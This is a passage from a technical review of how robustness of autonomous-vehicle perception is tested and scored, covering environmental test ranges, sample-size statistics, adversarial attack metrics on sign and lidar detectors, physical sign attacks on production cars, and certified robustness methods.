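A second requirement supplies the range. The detector must keep its mAP of 0.90 over six features of the environment, in what Hawkins calls a simplified list:

| Feature | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
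| Obscured part of the sign | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

A separate rule requires data for each viable combination of these settings. Together they make

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations. Some are not viable. If only the sun can cause glare, for example, removing the combinations of glare and darkness leaves 1,296. But oncoming headlights also cause glare, so even this reduction is open to dispute.

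The example uses about 52,000 images of traffic signs from German roads, in 43 classes. If the images were spread evenly over the classes and all 1,728 combinations, there would be 0.7 images of each class in each combination. Hawkins sets aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, so the test set would have 0.14. Real collections are much less even, because drivers meet many clean signs in daylight and very few damaged, half-hidden ones in fog.

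Hawkins found too few images with heavy rain and added artificial ones, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. This provides an image for each combination, but altering one photograph a hundred times adds no new signs. The method also assumes that artificial weather is a good substitute for real weather, although scores in simulated fog poorly predict scores in real fog.

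Developers could test fewer combinations if they gave up some coverage. Covering every pair of settings takes at least 16 combinations, and every group of three at least 64. Pairs alone would not be enough here, because for the final test Hawkins adds images with combinations that domain experts consider especially difficult, and the example given combines three features: fog, an obscured sign and low light.

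### How much rain is "high"?

The rain, fog and light settings in Hawkins's table have no units, so two laboratories could test the same detector over quite different ranges. BSI had already published suitable units in an earlier specification, Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. It suggests these bands for rain:

| Category | Rainfall |
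|---|---|
| Light | below 2.5 mm/h |
| Moderate | 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h |
| Heavy | 7.6 to 50 mm/h |
| Violent | 50 to 100 mm/h |
| Cloudburst | above 100 mm/h |

"High" rain could mean 8 mm/h or 120 mm/h. Even a figure in mm/h is incomplete without the period and area over which it was averaged, which Khastgir also requires. An average of 10 mm/h over an hour could come from steady rain, or from ten minutes at 60 mm/h and fifty dry minutes, in which case the vehicle has to drive through the 60 mm/h rain.

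The specification recommends measuring fog by visibility in metres, and it defines day as above 2,000 lux and night as below 1 lux. Hawkins's table gives no such figures, so "dark" could mean a street at dusk or an unlit country road, where the light may be a thousand times weaker. The table needs these figures to meet the rule in ISO 34503 that every attribute must have an objective measurement. It also omits snow, which occurs on British roads.

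### The result in haze

The developers in the example start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck and train a YOLO detector. People not involved in development prepare the final test data. Hawkins considers fog particularly challenging for the detector, given the vehicle's sensors, and wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver.

The tests use DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal proof, and simulate fog with artificial haze. The selected model keeps an mAP of at least 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. The DeepCert paper's title describes a method for image classifiers, which don't output bounding boxes, so it is unclear how Hawkins obtained an mAP with it.

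The setting has no stated link to visibility either. If it means that every pixel is half original image and half fog colour, as in the simplest haze programs, then half of the light from the sign gets through. That corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres if the sign is 80 metres away, but only about 90 metres if it is 20 metres away, so the same setting can represent thin or fairly dense fog.

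The model meets the requirement for fog on its own if "high" fog means a setting of 0.5 or less, but it has not been shown to do so if "high" extends to 0.8. The published test varied only haze and kept the other five features fixed, so it covers at most four of the 1,728 combinations. It also did not measure human drivers, so it cannot show that the model is as good as one.

ISO/PAS 8800 allows for a model that meets its requirements over only part of the range. The model's developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. Hawkins mentions one possible response, restricting the system to fog up to a certain level, which keeps the pass mark at 0.90 but shortens the range. This is a sensible way to use a robustness test if the vehicle can measure the fog and stop using the system in time. Under ISO 34503, the vehicle is accordingly expected to compare current conditions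 with its permitted domain and anticipate when it will leave that domain.

### How many signs does a 95% claim need?

A detector that finds 19 signs out of 20 has a measured rate of 95%, but its true rate could easily be 85%. To support a claim of at least 95%, the test must be large enough that a detector below that level would rarely pass. The usual choice is to let it pass at most 5% of the time. If the test allows $k$ misses, the number of independent sightings $n$ must satisfy:

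$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,0.05^{\,i}\;0.95^{\,n-i} \le 0.05$$

The left side is the probability that a detector with a true rate of exactly 95% would miss $k$ signs or fewer. With no misses allowed, the inequality reduces to $0.95^n \le 0.05$, and the smallest $n$ that satisfies it is 59. The table gives the smallest test for three pass marks.

| Claimed detection rate | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 5 misses |
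|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 103 |
| at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 208 |
| at least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,049 |

Good detectors often fail the smallest test, which requires them to find all 59 signs. A detector with a true rate of 97% has a 17% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 99% has a 55% chance. To give the 97% detector an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs about 630 sightings. These figures apply to detection rates such as SR1. AP is not a simple share of successes, so testers have to estimate its uncertainty differently, for example by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test set.

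Fifty-nine sightings support a claim about one mix of conditions. Making a claim about each of the 1,728 combinations would take 59 sightings in each, or 101,952 in total, for stop signs alone. If no misses were allowed, a detector would need a miss rate of about one sign in 147,000 to have an even chance of passing. No manufacturer will run such a test on real roads. Manufacturers can realistically either claim an average across conditions, which can hide poor performance in one of them, or make separate claims about a few conditions chosen for their danger.

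Consecutive frames do not solve the problem. One approach to a stop sign yields about 180 frames, so a careless tester could collect 59 "sightings" in two seconds. But those frames show the same sign, with the same dirt, background and weather. If the detector misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Survey statisticians adjust for such clusters with a formula for the effective sample size:

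$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of frames in one approach and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 180 frames and a correlation of 0.5, one approach provides as much evidence as about two independent frames, so a tester would need 30 approaches to reach the equivalent of 59 independent frames. With a correlation of 0.1, one approach is equivalent to between nine and ten. A developer can estimate $\rho$ from recorded drives, but counting each physical sign once is safest.

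Because missed detections cluster in successive frames, an engineer who assumes they are independent would also set the pass mark for single frames too low. The vehicle gets many chances to see a sign, and if 5% of frames failed independently, three given frames in a row would all fail only once in 8,000 cases. With clustering, the true figure could be close to one in 20.

Similar arithmetic applies to the whole vehicle. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) derives validation targets for road tests from the framework in ISO 21448. Under the simplest assumptions, a vehicle must drive about 3X km without an accident to show with 95% confidence that it averages fewer than one accident per X km.

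### A range taken from a sensor's specification

For the syntactic input space, the sensor's documentation can supply a range with units. A lidar measures distance with a known error, so a detector should give nearly the same results when the points move by that amount. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) tests this with a framework called SORBET. Unlike most corruption tests, this test represents a sensor that is working normally.

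The manual of the Velodyne HDL-64E, the lidar that recorded the KITTI driving dataset, gives its measurement error as 5 centimetres, while the dataset's creators give 2. Pham and colleagues chose 2, reasoning that if a small error causes failures, a larger one will cause more. This is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but it would not be enough for approving a detector, because one that tolerates an error of 2 centimetres may still fail at 5.

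They altered 3,769 KITTI frames and ran five detectors on the original and altered versions. In some tests they shifted points across the whole scene at random. In others they shifted the points on an object in a single direction, which is almost the same as moving the object 2 centimetres. They also removed 60% of the points on each object to imitate a change from a white surface to a black one. The table shows the change in the number of detected objects. The ranges come from three ways of randomising the shifts.

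| Detector | Random shifts across the scene | Shifts in one direction on objects | 60% of object points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 6.0 to 9.6% | 2.0 to 3.4% | 20.8% |
| PointRCNN | 13.7 to 17.5% | 9.2 to 11.7% | 23.5% |
| Voxel RCNN | 4.9 to 6.4% | 4.2 to 5.9% | 15.0% |
| TED | 0.0 to 3.1% | 1.8 to 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Apollo 5.5 | 6.4 to 6.8% | about 4.1% | 20.1% |

Apollo is a complete driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and the other four detectors come from research. TED, the newest, is the most robust, but it detects only cars, which are easier to find than pedestrians because they are larger. The highest figure in the study, 23.5% for PointRCNN, comes from the change of colour. The highest figure for the lidar's stated measurement error is 17.5%.

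Some of these losses may be less serious than they look. Pham and colleagues count a car as detected only at an IoU of at least 0.7, and they found that the detectors' boxes typically had an IoU between 0.7 and 0.8 even on unaltered data. A car therefore counts as lost if its box's IoU falls from 0.71 to 0.69, although a vehicle would still brake for that car. The recordings also already contain the real lidar's error, so the test adds a second error to it.

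According to the abstract, removing two points can noticeably reduce detection, but the evidence is mixed. Removing one point in 10,000 changed PointRCNN's results by 17 objects, or 0.1%, while repeated runs on identical data differed by four to seven objects. Apollo's results changed by 2.5%, which Pham and colleagues attribute to its reliance on a total confidence score over all the points in a region. Three detectors did not change. The same three also showed zero change in one of the tests with small random shifts on objects, though the other two versions of that test affected hundreds of objects. A fault in how the software applied the shifts might explain the zero change.

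Pham and colleagues also fed the resulting position errors into Apollo's software for predicting where other vehicles will go. Errors of a few centimetres in every frame moved the final predicted position by up to 21.8 metres along the road, but an error of several metres moved it by less than 0.4 metres. A larger error should not normally change the prediction less, so differences between simulation runs probably explain much of this result.

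The study sets no pass mark. A sensor's specification gives the size of the error that a detector must tolerate, but it cannot be used to set the acceptable number of lost objects, because that depends on which objects they are and how close the vehicle is to them.

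## How is robustness to deliberate attacks scored?

Testers score robustness to attacks by using software to search a fixed range of input changes for one that causes errors, then measuring how well the perception system performs on the changed input. A high score can mean either that the model is robust or that the search was too weak to find a harmful change.

### What the attacker may change

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and can alter. In a white-box test, the attacker has full access to the model, including its internal settings. In a black-box test, the attacker lacks this access and often relies on transfer, preparing the attack on a public model in the hope that it also works on the target. Gupta and Passerone distinguish between attacks on a vehicle's training data, on the model itself and on its input. The scores in this section all measure robustness to attacks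 on the input.

For camera images, the commonest limit applies to every pixel separately:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the changed one, and $\epsilon$ the budget. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may rise or fall by at most 8. If every value changes by the full 8, the peak signal-to-noise ratio is 30 dB. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is stronger, at 22.3 dB, with about six times the squared error of that change. Yet an attack at this budget can leave a detector with almost no correct detections, because the change is chosen for its effect on that model.

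An attacker using printed patches may choose any colours inside them but cannot change the rest of the scene, so the attack budget limits the patches' area, position and number. For lidar, the budget limits how many points the attacker may add or remove and how far they may move the others.

These budgets cannot be converted into one another, and robustness within one need not carry over to another. *SABER* (2025) optimised a specially shaped object against an ordinary bird's-eye-view detector, then placed it in the scene to test a version of the detector trained on images attacked at 8/255. The object still substantially lowered that version's NDS and mAP.

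Some benchmarks put attacks on the same severity scale as weather. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) limits pixel changes to 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 at levels 1 to 3 for two attacks, but to 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 for another, so level 1 of that attack has the same limit as level 3 of the others. The detector BEVFormer has an NDS of 51.8 on clean images. Its average over the three levels is 28.2 under PGD, a standard attack that improves its change step by step, and 26.7 in simulated darkness. A developer can estimate how often a vehicle drives in the dark, but how often it meets an attack depends on what attackers decide to do, so an average of the two scores has no clear meaning.

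### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

For a classifier, the usual score is accuracy under attack, also called robust accuracy. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest change found that makes the model mislabel image $x$, then accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of the $N$ test images that need a larger change:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[d(x) > \epsilon\right]$$

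The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image that the model mislabels without any attack has $d(x) = 0$ and never counts as correct. For a detector, mAP under attack is the ordinary mAP computed on the attacked images.

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attacks succeed. A hiding attack is meant to make the detector miss a real object, an appearing attack to make it report an object that is not there, and a misclassification attack to make it assign an object the wrong class. mAP combines the effects of all three in one score, though a hidden stop sign and an invented one lead the vehicle to make opposite mistakes. When ASR is reported separately for each type, the hiding and misclassification rates are divided by the number of real objects, and the appearing rate by the number of attempts to create a false detection.

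The choice of denominator can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Suppose a scene contains 100 cars, the detector misses 30 of them on clean data, and an attack hides 35 more. Counting all 65 missed cars out of 100 gives a success rate of 65%. Counting only the 70 cars the detector found on clean data gives 50%, which is fairer because the attack did not cause the first 30 misses.

### Why a weak attack makes a model look robust

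*Corrupting Attention* (2026) compares several attacks on detection transformers. Its main example is a version of DETR with a clean mAP of 42.1.

| Attack | Largest change per pixel | mAP left |
|---|---|---|
| EBAD | – | 34.9 |
| OATB | about 20/255 | 26.6 |
| AttentionFool | – | 21.0 |
| AFOG | 8/255 | about 4 |
| The paper's own attack | 8/255 | 0.97 |

A tester who used only OATB would report that the detector keeps over 60% of its mAP, even though OATB has 2.5 times the budget of the attack that leaves 2%. Some attacks in the comparison were prepared on a different model. Such attacks also tend to do less damage to transformers if that model is of an older type.

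The error always goes in the same direction. If an attack finds a harmful change, that change exists. If it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy that the model would keep against the best possible attacker. (A certified radius gives a limit from the other side, because it rests on a proof instead of a search.)

One simple way to check whether an attack ran long enough is to give it more steps. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* plots detectors' mAP on COCO against the number of search steps, from 0 to 20, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. If mAP is still falling at the last step, the attack had not finished. A flat curve is more reassuring, but the search may only have got stuck.

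Standard suites address the problem by running several different attacks. AutoAttack runs four in sequence and has no settings for the tester to choose, so nobody can weaken it by accident. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, relies on it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a fixed suite doesn't show how much a better attack would lower the score. They run a large pool of attacks and keep the smallest harmful change that any of them finds for each image. They then choose subsets of the pool that need less computation and come close to the same result. On 13 classifiers not used to choose the subsets, the subsets matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 to 13, depending on how the size of a change is measured. The pool is still limited to known attacks.

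Rankings also depend heavily on the attack budget. Moving it away from RobustBench's reference value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places under one measure of perturbation size, and all ten ImageNet models by at least two under another. *LipSSD* (2026) shows the same effect for detectors on KITTI. At small budgets, one of its two designs sometimes has the higher mAP under attack, even though it loses more, because its clean mAP is higher. At a large budget, the other design has the higher mAP under every attack.

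Plotting each model's accuracy against the attack budget shows where the curves cross and the ranking of models changes. Scionis and colleagues rank each model by the area between its curve and the best score that any model reached at each budget. This avoids choosing a single budget, but it gives equal weight to changes that an attacker could make and changes that they could not. A developer whose threat model specifies a budget should read the curve at that budget.

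### Attacks that take the defence into account

Many defences add a step that finds and removes suspicious patches before the detector processes the image. Testing that step properly requires an adaptive attack, which targets the detector and the defence together, as a well-informed attacker would.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, built a benchmark of 94,000 images from 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7, averaged over the attacks. The table gives the results of four defences.

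| Defence | Mean AP for people | Lowest AP for people | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.5 s |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.4 s |

The top three have almost equal mean scores, but they differ by up to 15 points in the worst combination of detector and attack. An attacker would prefer that combination. PAD is also far too slow for a moving vehicle.

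Earlier studies often scored a defence by how accurately it located the patch. NAPGuard was clearly the best on that measure and NutNet was only average, yet attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the detector's precision on the attacked object itself. The table's scores come from patches prepared against the detectors without their defences, so they show how the defences perform against an attacker who does not know about them. In separate tests, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the existing defences.

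### Five attacks on four lidar detectors

In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) tested two older lidar detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, against five attacks. Three white-box attacks moved, added or removed points, and a fourth white-box attack disrupted the features that the network computes. The fifth attack, LiDAttack, was black-box. The table gives the percentage of average precision lost on nuScenes, for cars and then for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists combined.

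| Detector | Clean mAP | Points moved | Points added | Points removed | Features disrupted | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 58.0 | 65.5 / 85.8 | 3.9 / 21.9 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 16.6 / 41.9 | −0.1 / 0.9 |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5 | 38.9 / 81.5 | 7.8 / 31.8 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 17.5 / 30.1 | 0.3 / 2.6 |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9 | 20.2 / 38.9 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 19.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
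| PointPillars | 35.9 | 10.0 / 23.9 | 85.4 / 36.5 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 8.6 / 26.1 | 0.0 / 1.0 |

CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D divide space into small blocks and are most vulnerable to attacks that move lidar points. On the Waymo dataset, moving points reduced their precision on cars by 91.0% and 88.5%, respectively. The other two detectors divide space into vertical columns, which makes them less sensitive to moved points but more sensitive to added ones.

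Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that column-based detectors are more robust overall, but this depends on the attack and the class. PointPillars has the smallest worst-case loss for pedestrians and riders (36.5%) and the largest for cars (85.4%). The table also gives relative losses, which make detectors with low clean scores look more robust. FocalFormer3D has almost twice the mAP of PointPillars before an attack, so it may still be the better detector after losing a larger share of its score.

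They also conclude from the last column that the models are robust to black-box attacks. The evidence for this is thin, because a single attack that barely affects four different detectors may be a weak attack.

The study scores the detectors on five criteria. One is the effect on classification, which includes precision, confidence, and the numbers of real objects missed and nonexistent objects reported. The attacks mostly made detectors miss real objects rather than report nonexistent ones. Confidence sometimes fell further than precision. When the attack moved points, FocalFormer3D's precision on cars fell by 38.9% and its confidence by 59.2%. The loss of confidence matters if a vehicle ignores detections below a fixed confidence threshold.

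Another criterion is the accuracy of the boxes for objects that the detector still found. Attacks affected the boxes' heading more than their position or size, and a planner uses heading to predict where a car will go. Chandorkar and colleagues also grouped objects by distance, with limits at 20, 35 and 50 metres. Near objects usually resisted attacks better, but not when the attack moved points or disrupted features. Having more laser points on an object also helped in most combinations, but not all. The last criterion is where the attacked points lie on the object. Removing points from the middle of an object did much more harm than removing them from its edges.

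Their attack success rate excludes objects that the detector missed on clean data and counts an attack as successful if confidence drops below 0.15, even when the class is still right. By this definition, moving points succeeded against 70% of objects on average, and the other white-box attacks each succeeded against 48 to 50%. They defend the threshold by pointing out that 0.10 gives the same rates. The rates match to three decimal places for all four attacks, probably because the software had already discarded detections with confidence between 0.10 and 0.15.

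### Signs in front of production cars

Until 2024, researchers had tested physical sign attacks almost entirely on research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published hiding attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They prepared each attack on two public detectors and tested it on the stop signs and 25 mph signs that each car could recognise. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

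In 28 of the 30 cases, the car recognised the sign in every run. In the other two, it missed the sign in all three runs. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models. The published rates also did not predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% succeeded against one car.

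The average understates the risk to owners of the affected car. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car model, which missed the sign under two of the six attack versions tried. An attacker who can rent that model can find out which version works and use only that one.

Three runs are also very few. Wang and colleagues argue that they cannot calculate statistical significance when a combination's results are all the same, but a confidence limit is easy to calculate. An attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in 5% of such tests. The 28 failures therefore show that the attacks are unreliable as a group, but they are weak evidence about any single combination.

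### Allowing for a system that remembers

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. These cars store a detected sign with its location and keep it until they have passed that location.

If a car remembers a sign after detecting it once, hiding a real sign is much harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. Making the car detect a nonexistent sign is easier, because one false detection is enough. For example, an attack that always works in the nearer half of the approach and never in the farther half has an average success rate of 50% per frame for either aim. Against a car with this memory, it would succeed 0% of the time at hiding a sign and 100% of the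 time at inventing one.

They propose two scores that allow for this. They divide the detection distance $d$ into $n$ segments and measure the attack's success per frame in each, $f_i$. If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store a sign, it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

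SysHA is the estimated success rate of a hiding attack on the whole system, and SysAA is the estimated success rate of an appearing attack. With five chances and a success rate of 50% per frame, SysHA is 3% and SysAA is 97%.

The table applies SysHA to the three published attacks, measured on research models within 30 metres.

| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, SysHA |
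|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Correcting for memory can reverse a comparison between attacks. SIB's hiding attack succeeds about three times as often as its appearing attack when success is measured per frame and the attacker has full access to the model. When memory is included, the appearing attack has the higher success rate, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for the hiding attack.

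SysHA is useful for showing that per-frame averages can mislead, but its exact value depends heavily on the storage time $t$, which is unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore average over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second. For an attack with a 90% success rate per frame over 30 metres at 30 miles per hour, SysHA is 79% if $t$ is 1 second and 1% if $t$ is 0.05 seconds.

The formula also treats the segments as independent, although missed detections tend to cluster. If an attack with a 50% success rate per frame works throughout half of all approaches and never in the others, its true success rate is 50%, but the formula gives 3%. SysHA can therefore make a vehicle look much safer than it is.

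In the road test, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, which by the same formula gives a car 22 seconds to recognise a sign over the last 50 metres. At 30 miles per hour, the car would have less than four seconds, and a hiding attack would have to work for only a sixth as long. Some of the 28 failures might therefore have been successes at normal speed.

Later work supports the prediction that inventing a sign is easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested fake speed-limit and children-crossing signs on two production cars, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed the fake sign in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. In a simulator, a self-driving car stopped for the study's fake stop sign in all ten runs, but never for fake signs from earlier attacks, which its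 detector recognised only at short range.

An appearing attack counts as an error only if people can tell that the object is not a sign. Of the 121 people in the study, 21% thought the attack image contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an image of a genuine sign, so the detector was wrong by the judgment of most observers. Even when a car displays the false sign on its dashboard, that does not show that a production car would brake for it.

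### Does a safety case need attack tests?

Schnitzer and colleagues leave attack tests out of their safety case for a driverless regional train. They say the risk analysis rated the likelihood of someone preparing adversarial inputs for the train as negligible, and that even academics doubt the benefit of testing and hardening models against them. In place of these tests, they require only a written argument, approved by experts, that robustness to attacks is not needed.

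Gupta and Passerone treat resistance to attack as part of a road vehicle vision system's robustness, and list physical attacks that use stickers, shadows and 3D-printed objects. They call for shared datasets, metrics and test protocols.

Evidence from road vehicles partly supports the doubts about benefit. An attacker who could change individual pixels would need access to the images inside the vehicle, and could probably do more direct damage from there. Fooling the detector also may not affect how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail had no effect once the full driving system was running. It concludes that researchers should test attacks on real hardware with the whole system driving. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine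 Learning* (2025) likewise scores attacks by whether a simulated car completes its route and stays in its lane.

These findings are a good reason not to use mAP at 8/255 as a pass mark, but they do not justify skipping tests with physical objects. The argument that attacks are unlikely is also weaker on the road, where anyone can reach a sign. Past accidents cannot show how often attacks will happen, because an attack design that works on one car will work on others of the same model, and anyone can copy it.

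ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, which a separate standard covers, so a manufacturer can reasonably keep these tests out of its safety case if its security team runs them and reports the results. The time required is not a major obstacle, since Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each.

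## Can robustness be proved over a whole range of inputs?

Researchers can prove that a network gives the right answer for every input in a stated range around one test image. So far, that range has usually covered either changes too small to see or, for small networks, variation in a single physical parameter such as haze.

A test covers only the inputs tried. A sign classifier that is right at haze settings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 could still fail at 0.25. A proof of robustness for every setting up to 0.3 would rule that out. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method determines whether the range contains an error. A conservative method either proves that it contains none or gives no result, which can happen even when the model is robust over the whole range.

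The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same throughout the range. It is a lower limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker, while accuracy under an actual attack is an upper limit.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier into one with a provable range. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and outputs the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that this majority label cannot change if the image changes by less than the certified radius:

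$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability of the most common label, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In the worst case, all the remaining votes go to the runner-up, and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

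With noise of 0.25 and a top-class probability of 0.99, the radius is

$$R = 0.25 \times 2.326 \approx 0.58$$

If the allowed change is spread evenly over an image with a million pixel values, each value can change by 0.58/1,000, or about 0.15 of one grey level out of 255. An attacker could also apply the whole change to a single value, which would shift it by 148 grey levels.

The proof works because changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the shift is small. In the worst case, all the copies the classifier gets wrong lie in the direction of the shift. Even then, a change of size 0.25 lowers the top class's share of the votes only from 99% to 91%. A change of size 0.58 could lower it to 50%, and the majority might change.

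Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it from a sample. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the usual settings as 100,000 noisy copies per image and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, testers can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95 with noise of 0.25. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the copies harder to classify, as the ImageNet results show.

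| Radius | Same radius spread evenly, in grey levels | Noise | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original classifier, so a vehicle would have to run the vote while driving to benefit from it. Certifying 30 frames a second with these settings would take three million runs of the network every second.

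Later work has improved certified accuracy more than it has widened the range of inputs covered. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the best results come from removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification. Another approach avoids sampling by building networks whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled such networks to a billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8% at a radius of 1, still less than one grey level per pixel value. More training data also helps, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that doubling the data improves certified accuracy by only about 5% on the small images of CIFAR-10.

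### From labels to boxes

Majority voting works for a classifier because every noisy copy of the input gets exactly one label. A detector may return four boxes for one copy and five for the next, in a different order, so their outputs can't be put to a simple vote. Averaging the boxes would not solve this, because the average of a box on one car and a box on another could lie on the empty road between them.

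Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, solve this with median smoothing. They group the boxes by class and by region of the image, sort them by position, and take the median of each box edge over 2,000 noisy copies. Their noise is 0.25 and their radius 0.36. For any change within that radius, the median can move only between two percentiles of the edge positions found on the original image:

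$$\underline{p} = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.36}{0.25}\right) \approx 7.5\% \qquad\qquad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.36}{0.25}\right) \approx 92.5\%$$

If an edge's predicted position varies little across most of the noisy copies, these two positions are close together. Chiang and colleagues then compute the lowest IoU with the true box that the four edge ranges allow. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and each predicted edge is certain to lie within 10 pixels of the true one. The worst case is a box of 80 by 80 pixels, with an IoU of 0.64. At 15 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.49, which is below the common threshold of 0.5.

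On COCO, the detector YOLOv3 had an average precision of 48.7%. Smoothing lowered it to 32.0% without any attack, and the certified average precision was 4.2%. An actual attack on the smoothed detector reduced recall by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is probably quite loose. Part of the looseness comes from the scoring, because certified precision divides the number of provably correct boxes by the largest number of boxes that could appear. The attack may also have been weak, since it took only 20 steps and estimated each step from five noisy copies.

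Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, use intervals instead of samples. Their software calculates how far each edge of the box can move over the whole range of image changes, then finds the lowest possible IoU exactly. A simpler method bounds the overlap and the combined area separately, so it can pair the smallest overlap with the largest combined area even if no single box has both. At one noise level, the exact method proved 97.2% of boxes stable, compared with 25.0% for the simpler method.

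The test used synthetic 256-by-256-pixel images of a runway seen from an approaching aircraft. A box counts as stable if its IoU stays at or above 0.5. The sizes below assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Change | Largest change, in grey levels | Boxes proved stable |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, each pixel value separately | 0.10 | 97.2% |
| Noise, each pixel value separately | 0.15 | 75.0% |
| Noise, each pixel value separately | 0.20 | 27.8% |
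| Brightness, all values together | 1.0 | 94.4% |
| Brightness, all values together | 1.5 | 86.1% |
| Brightness, all values together | 2.0 | 66.7% |

The software could prove stability over a brightness range ten times as large as the noise range. Noise can vary in 196,608 independent ways in such an image, while brightness varies in only one.

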